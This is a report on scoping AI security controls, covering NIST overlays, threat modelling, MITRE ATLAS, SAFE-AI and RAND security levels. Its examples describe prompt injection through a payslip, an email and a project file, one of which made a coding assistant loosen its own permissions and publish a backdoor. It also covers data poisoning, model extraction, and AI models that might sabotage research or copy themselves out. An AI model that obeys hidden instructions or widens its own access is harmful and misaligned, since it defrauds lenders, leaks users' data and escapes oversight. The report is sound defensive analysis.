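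### Dividing guidance by ownership

NIST's division between on-premises and third-party models is a simple way of scoping by ownership. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a vendor of cloud computing and AI services, has a more detailed one. Its Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix sorts an organisation's use of generative AI into five scopes:

1. Employees use a public AI application, such as a consumer chatbot.
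2. The organisation buys business software that has generative AI built in.
3. It builds its own application on a model that another company trained.
4. It fine-tunes another company's model with its own data.
5. It trains a model itself.

The organisation controls more of the system with each successive scope, so it has more to secure. In the first scope it can do little except decide whether employees may use the chatbot and what they may type into it. In the fifth it has to protect the training data, the weights and the application. The matrix helps a buyer see early which safeguards to build and which to ask a supplier about. But it is a vendor's account of how responsibilities are divided between vendors and customers, so a buyer should check it against the contract.

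The AWS matrix and NIST's division can give different answers, because a firm can host a model it does not own. Suppose a firm downloads a freely available model and runs it on its own servers. NIST would presumably call this an on-premises model. The AWS matrix would probably put it in the third scope, along with applications that send requests to a rented model over the internet. But only the firm running the downloaded model has to patch the servers and protect the weights from tampering. NIST's outline has placeholders for definitions of "on-premises model" and "third-party hosted model" but does not yet define them.

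The data centre itself may have yet another owner. In 2026 NIST issued a draft on the security of AI data centres, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that when a data centre has several customers, the draft divides responsibility for security among the operator, the tenants and the model owners. The draft's security measures focus more on the operator. A bank that trains a model in a rented data centre would therefore find only some of its duties in the draft, even though it would own the model outright and fall in the fifth AWS scope.

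### Dividing guidance by sector and stage of adoption

The US financial sector has its own AI guidance, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, released on 19 February 2026. The Cyber Risk Institute (an industry body) and a council that coordinates the sector's security developed it with the Treasury and more than 100 financial institutions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). It adapts NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document for all industries, to what the U.S. Treasury calls the "operational, regulatory, and consumer protection considerations" of finance.

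The framework contains 230 control objectives covering governance, data, model development, validation, monitoring and suppliers. Each objective is a result that an organisation's controls should achieve, so it is less specific than an SP 800-53 control. Many of the risks involved are not security risks, since a lender could treat applicants unfairly even if its credit model were secure from attackers.

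An institution first completes a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then uses a matrix that links each objective to a statement of the risk involved. The framework sorts the objectives by stage of adoption so that institutions can scale their risk management, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* describes the other two parts, a user guide and a reference guide to the objectives. Josh Magri, head of the Cyber Risk Institute, said both community banks and multinationals could use the framework, American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* reported.

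Sector guidance can refer to rules that general guidance has to leave out. KPMG's *Deconstructing Cyber Risk Institute* lists US supervisory guidance on the risks of financial models, Singapore's AI guidelines for financial institutions and the EU's AI Act among this framework's sources. A bank's compliance team already works with some of these and can see how the objectives relate to them. Although the framework is voluntary, firms are also under some pressure to follow it. Lowenstein Sandler points out that examiners inspect financial firms, and that state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice.

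Scoping by stage gives small organisations a place to start, which the Cyber AI Profile may not do if NIST drops its priority ratings. But the stage measures how much AI an institution uses, which is only loosely related to how much harm an attack could do. For example, a small lender whose only AI system is a chatbot with access to customers' accounts would count as an early adopter by most measures, but an attack on the chatbot could expose every customer.

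### A system that fits two categories

Many systems combine several kinds of AI. Suppose a bank has used its own predictive model to score loan applications for years, and now adds a rented language model to handle applicants' documents and questions. Applicants upload their payslips and ask questions in ordinary language. The language model extracts their income and other figures, passes these to the scoring model, and explains the result.

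NIST allows organisations with several types of AI to use the overlays together. The bank would apply the predictive overlay to the scoring model and the generative overlay to the language model. The generative overlay would fit imperfectly, because its use case covers employees and the bank's users are applicants.

The connection between the models is the more serious difficulty. An applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip that makes the language model report twice the real income. The scoring model's input validation would accept the figure because it would be in the correct format and within the expected range. Restricting inputs to trusted sources would not help either, because the figure came from the bank's own software. The bank could catch the fraud by having other software, or a person, compare the extracted figure with the original payslip or the employer's records. A team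 that used only the predictive overlay would have little reason to add this check. The generative overlay might prompt the team to check the language model's output, but only if NIST writes it with connected systems in mind.

Under the AWS matrix, the language model falls in the third scope, or the fourth if the bank fine-tunes it. The bank built the scoring model itself, which would otherwise suggest the fifth scope, but the matrix covers only generative AI and the scoring model isn't generative. The bank can still ask who is able to change each part. It can retrain the scoring model itself, but must rely on the supplier to make the language model more resistant to hostile instructions. The check between the two models is therefore more important, because the bank controls it entirely. However, looking at ownership alone would not have led the bank to consider the payslip.

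The financial framework avoids the problem of type, because both models belong to a bank and support a lending decision, but the bank's adoption stage is hard to determine. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* describes the questionnaire as a way to find "your organization's current AI adoption stage", which suggests one answer for the whole institution, yet this bank is experienced with predictive models and new to language models. If its long history with credit scoring puts it at an advanced stage, it will get more objectives. That is the safer mistake, because a bank placed at an early stage may put off objectives that the new system needs immediately.

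For security, the bank should start with each model's type, because type has the most influence on which attacks are possible. It can then use ownership to decide who will carry out each safeguard, and the financial framework to check its wider duties to customers and regulators. The analysis also needs a separate entry, with an owner and a test, for the link between the two models, because none of the three schemes has a category for it.

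## How does a threat model decide which controls apply?

A threat model gives the bank a better chance of finding the altered payslip than sorting its models into categories did, because the fraud took place between two models. The threat model's author draws the whole system, follows the data from one part to the next, and asks at each point who could interfere and how. The author then chooses the controls that would hinder a plausible attack.

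SP 800-53 covers threat modelling in SA-11(02), a control enhancement for developers. NIST includes this enhancement among the sample entries for predictive AI, but it is not in the moderate baseline, so an organisation could follow that baseline in full without writing a threat model.

### The procedure

Practitioners differ over the names and order of the steps, but most would recognise this version, applied here to the manufacturer's maintenance model:

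1. Draw the system and its trust boundaries. The drawing shows the sensors, the repair database, the nightly retraining job, the running model and the software that raises work orders, with arrows for the data that passes between them. A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass between parts that different people control, such as the point where an outside contractor's repair report enters the firm's database.
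2. List the assets and entry points. The main asset is an accurate forecast, since a wrong one could stop a production line. Entry points are the places where somebody could put something into the system or take something out. Here they include the sensor network, the repair form, administrators' accounts and the software libraries that the retraining job downloads.
3. Describe the attackers by their goals, knowledge and access. A contractor who is paid per repair might want the model to predict too many failures. That contractor can write repair records but probably knows little about how the model works.
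4. List the attacks. A reference list helps here, because few engineers could name every known attack on a model from memory. The author keeps those for which some attacker has both a motive and the necessary access.
5. Match each attack to a mitigation, which is any measure that makes the attack harder, and then to a control. To hinder the contractor, the firm could compare repair reports with the parts used. In SP 800-53 this would come under SI-10, the control on checking inputs.
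6. Drop what does not apply, and write down why.

For four common attacks, the result might look like this:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Situation at the manufacturer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A way to add or change training data | Contractors write repair records | Keep SI-10 for the records and AC-06 for the retraining job |
| Evasion | A way to alter inputs to the running model | Anyone who can reach a sensor could try | Keep SI-10 for the readings, plus monitoring |
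| Model extraction | The ability to query the model | Only the firm's own software can do so | Drop query limits |
| Membership inference (finding out whether a record was in the training data) | The ability to query the model, and a record worth asking about | The data describes machines, not people | Drop privacy controls such as consent |

Research supports keeping the poisoning row. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al.) describes work on models that detect attacks on industrial control systems. Operators often retrain these models on data from the running plant to account for gradual changes in the equipment. An attacker who imitates faulty sensors during retraining can cause the model to miss a later attack.

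The reasons in the last column matter as much as the decisions, because a reason can stop being true. If the manufacturer began selling forecasts to other factories through a website, outsiders could query the model and extraction would become possible. Whoever builds the website could use the written reasons to see which controls to restore, which they couldn't do from a list of excluded controls alone.

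A control may not stop the attack it is matched to. Poisoning that makes a model worse overall usually shows up in ordinary accuracy measures, according to Vassilev and colleagues, but poisoning aimed at a few particular outputs is notoriously hard to defend against. Someone would probably notice if the contractor distorted every forecast, but might not if the contractor distorted only those for a single pump. The threat model should record this remaining risk alongside the control.

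### How NIST arranges and numbers attacks

The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2 E2025, is a convenient list for the fourth step. It separates attacks on predictive AI from attacks on generative AI, then classifies them by the stage of the model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These headings largely match what a threat model must record about an attacker.

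An attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", meaning they know everything about the model and its training data, to "black-box", meaning they know almost nothing and may only be able to send queries. An attacker's capabilities include control of the training data, the model, its source code or the inputs it receives after training. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add control of outside resources such as web pages and emails, which makes indirect prompt injection possible.

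Each attack has an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". The next two digits give a broad heading:

- .01: availability, or stopping people from using the system
- .02: integrity, or making it give wrong results
- .03: privacy, which here includes the secrecy of the model itself
- .04: misuse, or getting round the limits on what a generative model will produce
- .05: supply chain

A third digit identifies the attack. Model extraction is .031, for example, because it comes under privacy.

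In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev said the new index would allow precise references to attacks and help companies build products that check compliance. However, an attack's number does not always indicate the attacker's goal. Prompt injection is numbered .018, which looks like an availability attack, but the index also lists it under integrity, privacy and misuse. A compliance product that searched for privacy threats by selecting numbers starting with .03 would miss it.

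The index also has gaps. Vassilev and colleagues discuss model extraction in their chapter on generative AI, but it is missing from the generative half of the index. The numbers .016 and .017, for ways of disabling a system through indirect prompt injection, appear only in the text. In June 2025 NIST posted a notice that the index's first page contains an error. These problems matter because NIST's method for writing overlays starts by mapping this taxonomy to SP 800-53. An author who worked from the index alone could write a generative overlay that omits model extraction.

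The 2025 edition has less than a page specifically on agents, and its index has no heading for them. The draft successor by Hamin and four co-authors, SP 2400-102e2026, focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, according to NIST's announcement. Its agent index should let whoever writes the overlay for agents cite a numbered attack on an agent instead of using the closest number for generative AI. The draft still classifies attacks by life-cycle stage, goals, capabilities and knowledge, so an existing threat model should not need a new structure. The threat model's author should still note which edition the attack numbers came from.

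### From model extraction to SC-07(10)

NIST's January 2026 outline for predictive AI maps model extraction, numbered .031, to three of its eleven sample controls: SC-05(03), on detecting denial-of-service attacks; SC-07(10), on preventing exfiltration (removing information from a system without permission); and SI-04(02), on real-time monitoring.

NIST's main reason for SC-07(10) is that information about a model can help an attacker develop more sophisticated attacks. This is well founded, as Vassilev and colleagues also describe model extraction as often a step towards other attacks. An attacker who has learned a model's design and weights can use the stronger white-box methods against it.

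This is a reason to prevent extraction, but it is less clear that SC-07(10) would prevent it. Extraction works through ordinary queries, and SP 800-53 mostly discusses other routes under SC-07(10). It suggests looking for malicious software that contacts its owner, data hidden inside other data, and unnecessary network connections, none of which an extraction attack requires. The suggestion closest to extraction is to analyse traffic for unusual volumes.

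For model extraction, Vassilev and colleagues recommend limiting the number of queries and detecting suspicious ones, but warn that determined attackers with enough resources can get round both. In its SC-07(10) entry, NIST recognises that information can leak through use of the application but doesn't mention query limits. Its entry for SI-04(02) fits better because it covers automated detection of activity that suggests someone is trying to learn about the model. SC-05(03) is the weakest match of the three because NIST's text for it is mainly about corrupted data, uncontrolled queries and update cycles that exhaust the system, which sounds more like .014, an attack that wastes a model's computing power.

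NIST also supports the SC-07(10) entry with a quotation from the taxonomy: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The quotation comes from the chapter on generative AI, where it concerns language models that repeat memorised training text when given its beginning. A model that outputs the probability of a pump failure can't repeat training text. NIST uses the quotation to support tests for places where an attacker could introduce data that makes later extraction easier. Those tests are sensible, but the chapter on predictive AI has better evidence for them. There, Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which poisoning a model's training data made it easier to infer general facts about that data, such as the share of records with a sensitive trait.

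NIST also attaches three other privacy attacks to SC-07(10), and they call for different mitigations. Differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record, protects against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. It offers no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the data and not the model. NIST lists it among further candidates as SI-19(06). The firm with the recruitment model would probably need differential privacy, but could easily conclude from the attack numbers that SC-07(10) was enough.

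SC-07(10) still belongs in the overlay because an intruder can also steal a model by copying its weights file, which the control directly addresses. NIST's stated reason better supports a control on queries, so the finished entry should either describe query limits or refer readers to SI-04(02).

### From evasion to its controls

NIST attaches .022, the number for evasion, to four sample controls. Two of them, SA-11(02) (threat modelling) and SA-15(08) (reusing what developers have learned about threats), are more for learning about evasion than for stopping it.

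SA-15(01), which covers quality metrics, is the best match. NIST suggests that developers measure a model's resilience against known attacks and not release it until it meets the organisation's standard. A recruitment firm could test whether trivial changes to a CV alter its score. The firm would still have to decide what result is good enough. Vassilev and colleagues say that building models that resist evasion without losing accuracy remains an open problem.

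NIST's reasoning for CM-04, impact analysis, is that small configuration changes can alter a model's behaviour. This concerns accidents by the operator rather than evasion, in which the attacker does not change the system. The control could still help indirectly against evasion if the firm repeated its resilience tests after each change.

SI-04(02) may be the most useful sample control against evasion in a running system. NIST's entry for it says automated tools should identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, but the only attack number attached is the one for model extraction. A team that searched the outline for .022, the number for evasion, would find four controls and miss this one. The numbers are good enough for finding where to start reading, but they aren't yet reliable enough for a team to drop a control because its attack number is missing from the threat model.

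### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS groups attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage of an operation, such as getting into a system or removing data from it. It also includes case studies of incidents and research exercises.

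Vassilev and colleagues use one of these cases in the taxonomy. VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files and helps security firms classify them, misclassified a family of ransomware because somebody had submitted many similar but not identical samples of it. The taxonomy treats this as an example of poisoning, which it defines before describing the access an attacker needs and the possible defences. ATLAS records the event itself, which helps readers judge whether the same thing could happen to them.

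Such records help a firm set priorities. Vassilev and colleagues say poisoning is difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training. Their real-world examples are VirusTotal, a Microsoft chatbot and Google's spam filter, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders supplied. The manufacturer's model also keeps learning, partly from contractors' reports, so the manufacturer should take poisoning more seriously than a firm whose model never changes after release.

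The taxonomy is better than ATLAS for checking that a threat model covers the known kinds of attack on a model, and for agreeing on terms with a supplier. It deliberately leaves out ordinary attacks on the computers around the model. ATLAS includes some of these, so it is more useful for tracing an attack from start to finish, planning an exercise or deciding what a monitoring team should look for. Neither lists SP 800-53 controls, but MITRE's separate SAFE-AI framework links ATLAS to them. If ATLAS has no case of an attack, that is only weak evidence that the attack is unlikely, because victims often don't disclose attacks and new systems have had little time to be attacked.

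Cisco (2025) argued that ATLAS, the NIST taxonomy and the lists from OWASP, a community security organisation, each cover only part of the range of threats. Cisco had an interest in making this criticism because it was presenting its own framework as more complete, although one of its employees was also an author of the NIST taxonomy. The criticism is fair, but for most teams it is still practical to use the taxonomy for its list of attacks and ATLAS for examples, since both are free.

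### Scoping by the strength of the attacker

Besides separating attacks by type, the threat model can separate attackers by how much skill, time and money they have. A locked cabinet may stop a curious employee but not a foreign intelligence service, even if both want the same file.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, matches security measures for model weights to the attackers they should withstand. It identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking weights and estimates how feasible each is for five categories of attacker: amateurs; opportunistic professionals; criminal syndicates and insiders; the most capable states in their routine operations; and the same states in their top-priority operations. For each category, it defines a security level, from SL1 to SL5, with a preliminary set of measures that should roughly withstand those attackers. RAND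 intended the report to help security teams at frontier AI companies update their threat models.

An organisation using the levels first decides which attacker it needs to withstand, then uses the matching level to find the measures it needs. This can save a lot of work. The manufacturer has no reason to plan for a major state's top-priority operations, so it can ignore almost everything specific to SL5. But the levels address the theft of model weights, and the manufacturer is more concerned about false repair records. Protecting the weights well could leave its forecasts as easy to poison as before.

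RAND has since extended the approach in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. It identifies 44 ways to attack these and proposes five security levels, again matched to five strengths of attacker. The advice depends heavily on the asset, because a company can keep weights in a few guarded places, but an engineer can give away an important technique in a short conversation. RAND calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. It sets out the protection a company would probably need against a given attacker, and leaves the company to decide whether it needs to withstand that attacker.

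### An SP 800-53 overlay for SL5

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turn the highest RAND level into an SP 800-53 overlay. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants frontier AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new hardware.

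Thiergart and colleagues start with an unusually specific threat model. The attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, and it may spend several years and up to $1 billion on the attack. The main use case is an AI company that is close to automating its own research. Besides model weights, the assets to protect include research, software, inputs that an attacker could use to poison a model and outputs that an attacker could use to copy one.

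Thiergart and colleagues' version of SC-07(10) shows how much a threat model can change a control. To stop an attacker from stealing the weights, they require hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave the protected area. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 93 days, even if nobody noticed and nothing else used the connection. They say the limit only works if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave.

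NIST's entry for the same control is about leaks through a model's answers. A limit on data transfer speed does little against those leaks, because a useful answer can contain very little data. Two organisations could therefore both report having SC-07(10) in place but be protected against quite different attacks. An auditor would need the threat model to know what to test.

The threat model also determines parts of the standard that have no equivalent in SP 800-53. Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on US government rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The rules that apply depend on whether the company is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about sabotage and theft of research. A method that only matches attacks to an existing catalogue cannot produce requirements the catalogue lacks, so the group had to write a separate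 section for buildings.

Some of the controls matched to serious threats may not work. The overlay requires companies to screen all outside data for content designed to poison or manipulate a model. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and they list the problem as an open question. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The standard usefully describes what defending against such attackers would require, but there is no evidence yet that a company following it would withstand them.

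### When a threat is missing from the model

The method's obvious weakness is that it produces no control for a threat nobody listed. If the manufacturer's drawing leaves out the tablets on which contractors write their reports, the manufacturer will do nothing to protect them, even if every later step is correct. A general list of controls is less exposed to this problem because it can include safeguards without anyone having to predict the attack.

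Even careful work can omit threats. Five of the taxonomy's fifteen numbered attacks on predictive AI appear in none of NIST's eleven sample entries, including backdoor poisoning, in which altered training data teaches a model to misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger. NIST says the sample is incomplete, so the final overlay may include them. A threat model built around attackers can also miss harm from an agent that nobody has attacked. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the separate practices that US agencies published for such harm in October 2026.

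One reply is to review the threat model regularly, as NIST does with its own taxonomy, which it has revised from a 2019 draft through editions in 2024 and 2025 to the current draft. An organisation should also review its threat model whenever the system changes, such as when it gains a new data source or user group. NIST's entry for SA-11(02) is too weak on this point because it leaves maintenance out of the relevant phases, listing only training and deployment. Under it, developers should update their understanding of threats "from development to deployment", but a model that retrains every night changes most during maintenance. Review also depends on somebody noticing the new threat, so it shortens exposure but cannot prevent it.

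Publishing threat models would let more people look for what is missing. For example, Thiergart and colleagues name AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company as a threat, and say that this version contains no measures specific to it. They also list their doubts and ask for evidence that would change the requirements. Readers can then plan for the gap or argue that it should be filled sooner. If Thiergart and colleagues had published only the controls, readers would have had to guess what they had considered.

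Publishing threat models would also help buyers. The manufacturer rents a forecasting model, and it could read the vendor's threat model to see whether the vendor had considered a dishonest employee. NIST's outline leaves open how a buyer checks a vendor's analysis, and publication would partly solve that problem.

Publishing a threat model for a particular system could tell attackers which threats the defender has ignored, since the document might include a detailed drawing and a list of accepted risks. The risk is much smaller for an overlay or a standard, which describes a class of systems without identifying anyone's servers. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the assumptions, including which attackers were considered and which were left out, and show the detailed drawing only to customers and auditors. A supplier could still publish a flattering account, so buyers should question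 it rather than accept it as proof.

The remaining way to limit the damage from an incomplete threat model is to keep a general baseline of controls beneath it. NIST's outline assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline, and Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to have most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. If the manufacturer left the contractors' tablets out of its threat model, the baseline would still require it to control who can log in and to scan for known weaknesses. Either measure might stop an intruder who had stolen a tablet.

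A baseline protects much less well against attacks that exist only because there is a model. Someone who extracts a rented model through its normal interface may have a valid account and break no access rule, and SC-07(10) is in none of the three baselines. Dropping an ordinary control because the threat model doesn't mention it adds risk for little benefit, since the organisation probably has the control already. But the author can't rely on a baseline to cover attacks on the model itself, so they should go through the taxonomy's full text one attack at a time and write a reason for each one left out.

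## How can guidance be divided by the parts of an AI system?

A threat model covers a whole system, but the people who act on it are often responsible for only one part. Dividing guidance by component gives each team less to read and can help an organisation notice a part that nobody is protecting.

### What an attacker could gain from each part

Frameworks draw the lines in different places, but most separate data, the model, the application, its tools and connections, and the infrastructure underneath.

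In an AI system, data does part of the job that code does in ordinary software, according to Google's *SAIF risk map components*, a page from the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF). Someone who corrupts training data can therefore change how a model behaves without touching any code. Attackers may also want the data itself, such as the CVs used to train a recruitment model. Controls specific to data include recording where it came from, checking it for tampering before training, and removing or labelling personal details.

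An attacker who copies a model gets something that was expensive to train and can practise attacks on it in private, while one who alters the model controls its output. A digital signature shows whether anyone has changed a model file since its publisher signed it. This check matters because some file formats run code as soon as a program loads them. *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI* (Srinivasan and Rao, 2026) describes two malicious models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that gave the attacker remote access when loaded. The attacker had deliberately damaged the files, so a scanner reported errors instead of detecting the threat. A signature would not have helped if the publisher was the attacker, so a firm also needs to test how a model behaves.

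Outsiders can send queries through the application. With enough queries, they can copy the model or use up its computing power, so the application should limit queries. It also displays the model's answers, so it should remove anything from them that a web browser might run as code.

An attacker who exploits an AI system's tools and connections gains access to whatever those tools can reach. In August 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that linked Drift, an AI chatbot, to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Srinivasan and Rao report that the attackers queried the accounts of more than 700 organisations over ten days. This was an ordinary theft of credentials that did not require fooling the chatbot, but it exposed a lot because the chatbot had such broad access. The main controls are narrow permissions, tokens that expire quickly and a user's approval before a tool changes anything.

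Someone who controls the infrastructure can steal the weights or replace the running model. Most of the controls are the usual ones for servers and networks. One addition is an inventory of models, because training saves intermediate versions. A nearly finished copy may sit on a training server while the security team protects only the published one.

### Google's risk map

Google divides an AI system into four areas and twelve components:

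- Data: data sources; data filtering and processing; training data
- Infrastructure: model frameworks and code; training, tuning and evaluation; data and model storage; model serving, which makes a finished model available to applications
- Model: the model itself; input handling; output handling
- Application: the application; the agents or plugins it calls

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* lists, for each of fifteen risks, the components where the risk enters the system, where somebody could encounter it, and where an organisation can reduce it. These are often different components. Evasion, for example, happens while a model is in use, but Google puts the remedy in training, tuning and evaluation. The team that sees the problem may therefore have to ask another team to fix it.

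Model exfiltration, the theft of a model's code or weights, is simpler to follow. The risk enters through poorly protected storage or serving systems, which is also where attackers exploit it and the organisation reduces it. Google matches it to three controls: an inventory of models and data, restrictions on who can access them, and development tools with secure default settings. A firm would start by finding every copy of the weights, then cut the number of accounts that can open them.

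Google treats copying a model through queries as a separate risk called model reverse engineering. It enters through the application, and the main control is limiting queries. This avoids the mismatch in NIST's outline between query attacks and SC-07(10).

The map is less useful for deciding exactly what to do. Advice to "harden" a serving system does not specify which settings to change. The word "agent" is also confusing, because Google uses it both for an application that can use tools and for a service that such an application calls. A team that restricted the permissions of one might think it had dealt with the other.

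The map now has two editions. Google donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project, as OASIS Open announced in *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025). CoSAI keeps its edition, the CoSAI Risk Map, in a public code repository, and listed a special interest group for the map in its review of its second year (CoSAI, 2026). According to Srinivasan and Rao, the CoSAI edition still had the same four areas in April 2026. The edition on Google's own site has an extension for agents. CoSAI intends to update its map continuously, so anyone who bases a checklist on it should record the date of their copy.

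### MITRE's SAFE-AI

SAFE-AI is closer to what an auditor needs, because it links threats to numbered SP 800-53 controls. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, published the framework in April 2025, four months before NIST proposed its own AI overlays. They divide a system into four elements:

- Environment: infrastructure, networks, computing power and storage
- AI platform: application software, AI software and the operating system
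- AI model: the program and algorithms that turn inputs into outputs
- AI data: data for training and tuning models

The central table lists about 40 threats. For each, it gives the relevant controls for each element, the risk that remains and a related entry in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Three rows show how the controls are distributed:

| Threat | Environment | AI platform | AI model | AI data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
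| Data poisoning | SC-07, SC-08 | None | SC-08 | AC-14, CM-07, SC-08, SI-04, SI-10 |
| Indirect prompt injection | None | AC-06, AU-06, CM-05, SI-03, SI-04, SI-10 | None | None |
| Excessive agency (an AI component has more access or freedom than it needs) | AC-06, CM-07 | AC-05, AC-06, CM-07 | CM-07 | None |

The manufacturer could use the first row to protect its repair records. Under AC-14, it would decide what anybody may do without logging in, which should not include adding a record. SC-08 would protect records on their way to the database, SI-10 would check their contents and SI-04 would monitor for unusual activity. Kressel and colleagues warn that the data an organisation uses as a reference for these checks may be incomplete or unrepresentative. A dishonest contractor with a valid login could still get past most of these controls.

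Kressel and colleagues list 100 controls that security plans for AI systems should include. They mark more than three-quarters as already in NIST's moderate baseline, and roughly half as applying only to the environment or the platform. Most organisations that follow the baseline will therefore recognise the list. The four elements add a reason to check each control in several places, for instance by extending the monitoring under SI-04 from servers to training data. To help with this, Kressel and colleagues give assessors interview questions and expected answers for each element.

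SAFE-AI's choice of controls is harder to rely on. At least seven of the eleven sample controls in NIST's outline for predictive AI are missing from SAFE-AI's 100, although three of the seven are enhancements whose base controls are included. NIST links least privilege (AC-06) specifically to poisoning, but SAFE-AI omits it from its rows for both data and model poisoning. SAFE-AI also recommends human approval for every action as a remedy for excessive agency, but it attaches SP 800-53's enhancement for human review, AC-04(09), only to a different threat, involving office automation software. These differences don't prove either list wrong, but they show that matching threats to controls involves a lot of judgement, so teams should read the explanation in each row as well as the control numbers.

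The elements fit some systems better than others. An email assistant's interface, tools and operating system all belong to the platform. The emails it reads don't clearly belong to any element, because "AI data" covers only training and tuning data. This may be why every control for indirect prompt injection is in the platform column.

### A security product in four parts

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) is a case study of engineers dividing a real product this way. The product, SEUXDR, collects logs from customers' computers, raises alerts and can respond to attacks. A language model reads the alerts and chooses the response. The engineers were preparing SEUXDR for the Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements.

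They divided the product into the dashboard and its gateway, the manager that analyses logs, the AI analyst, and the software agents on customers' computers. These agents are ordinary programs that carry out commands, not AI agents. The team then used three established methods to look for threats:

- STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, including tampering, denial of service and gaining extra privileges, for data flows through the dashboard, gateway and manager
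- The OWASP Top 10, a list of common weaknesses in web applications, for the web pages and programming interfaces
- MITRE ATT&CK for the software on customers' computers and the channel that carries commands to it

According to Koutidis and colleagues, none of the three covers unsafe autonomous actions, model drift (a gradual change in how well a model performs), escalation to privileged actions, or manipulation of the model through prompts. They took these four threats from the AI section of the Secure Controls Framework, a separate catalogue.

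The finding is weaker than it sounds, because the team says it did not apply any of the three methods to the AI analyst. STRIDE covers attackers who gain extra privileges, so it could well have led someone to ask whether the model might run a privileged command. ATLAS, which the team did not use, has an entry for prompt injection. Model drift is a better example of a gap, because it can happen without an attacker and all three methods focus mainly on attacks or exploitable weaknesses.

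The extra catalogue changed the result. The team recorded 30 risks and matched them to 65 controls, ten of which came from the AI section. Only four risks concerned AI and autonomous operation, but they needed 14 controls, as many as any other area. The most serious was that the model might take unexpected actions. To show that they had reduced this risk, the engineers needed evidence that a password policy and a list of user accounts would not have provided: records of the model's decisions and of human approvals, a test of its off switch, and a plan for reversing its actions.

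Three of the five authors work for Clone Systems, the company that makes the product, and no outside auditor had checked the results. The study is good evidence that a small team can do this kind of analysis, but it can't establish that the team found every important threat.

### Failures between the parts

Suppose a stranger emails the user of an AI assistant and hides an instruction in the message to forward a confidential contract. The mail server delivers the message correctly, the model follows an instruction in the text it receives, and the email tool sends the contract from a valid account. If a different team reviewed each of these three parts, every team could find nothing broken. The theft is possible because untrusted text reaches a model that can use a privileged tool.

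Srinivasan and Rao describe a similar weakness in Kilo Code, a coding assistant. An attacker could hide instructions in a text file describing a software project. When the assistant read the file, it would change its own settings to allow blocked commands, then publish code with a hidden way in for the attacker. Srinivasan and Rao say there was no code bug to find because the tool worked as designed. That goes a little too far, since a careful reviewer looking only at the assistant could have asked why it was able to change its own permissions. But to see how much damage was possible, the reviewer would have needed to consider the text file, the model and the publishing tool together.

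Component lists tend to split up an attack that begins with a manipulated prompt and ends with a harmful action. Google's map places prompt injection under the model and its input handling, and "rogue actions" under the application. Koutidis and colleagues list prompt manipulation under the AI analyst, and the misuse of commands to spread between computers under the software on those computers. Both lists include the start and end of the attack, but the reader has to connect them.

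### Following data across trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram, the drawing that begins a threat model, makes the connections between a system's parts easier to see. Its author has to draw an arrow wherever information passes from one part to another and mark each trust boundary the arrow crosses.

Koutidis and colleagues drew two boundaries for their product, and the arrows in their diagram suggest an attack that their table doesn't describe. An intruder tries to log in to a customer's computer with a username that contains an instruction. The computer records the attempt, and the manager raises an alert and passes it to the model. If the model followed the instruction, the manager would turn the model's decision into a command and send it back to the customer's computer. The connection between the computer and the manager is encrypted, and each side proves its identity, but these protections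 establish only which computer sent the log, not who wrote the text in it.

The product is partly protected because the software on customers' computers accepts only approved commands and people can review what the model does. But an approved command can still do harm. If disabling an account were approved, for example, an intruder might be able to lock out a legitimate employee. The team also left customers' log sources outside the product's official boundary. This boundary is reasonable for deciding what the manufacturer must certify, but the diagram still needs an arrow from those logs to the model.

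For the email assistant, a simple version of the analysis might look like this:

| Data flow | Who could influence it | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Email to model | Anyone who knows the address | Mark the text as untrusted |
| Model to file search | The user, or the author of an email | Limit access to files needed for the task |
| Model to outgoing email | The user, or the author of an email | Ask the user to approve the recipient and contents |
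| Model to stored memory | The user, or the author of an email | Record the source and keep users' memories separate |
| Model to screen | The user, or the author of an email | Remove links and images that could leak data |

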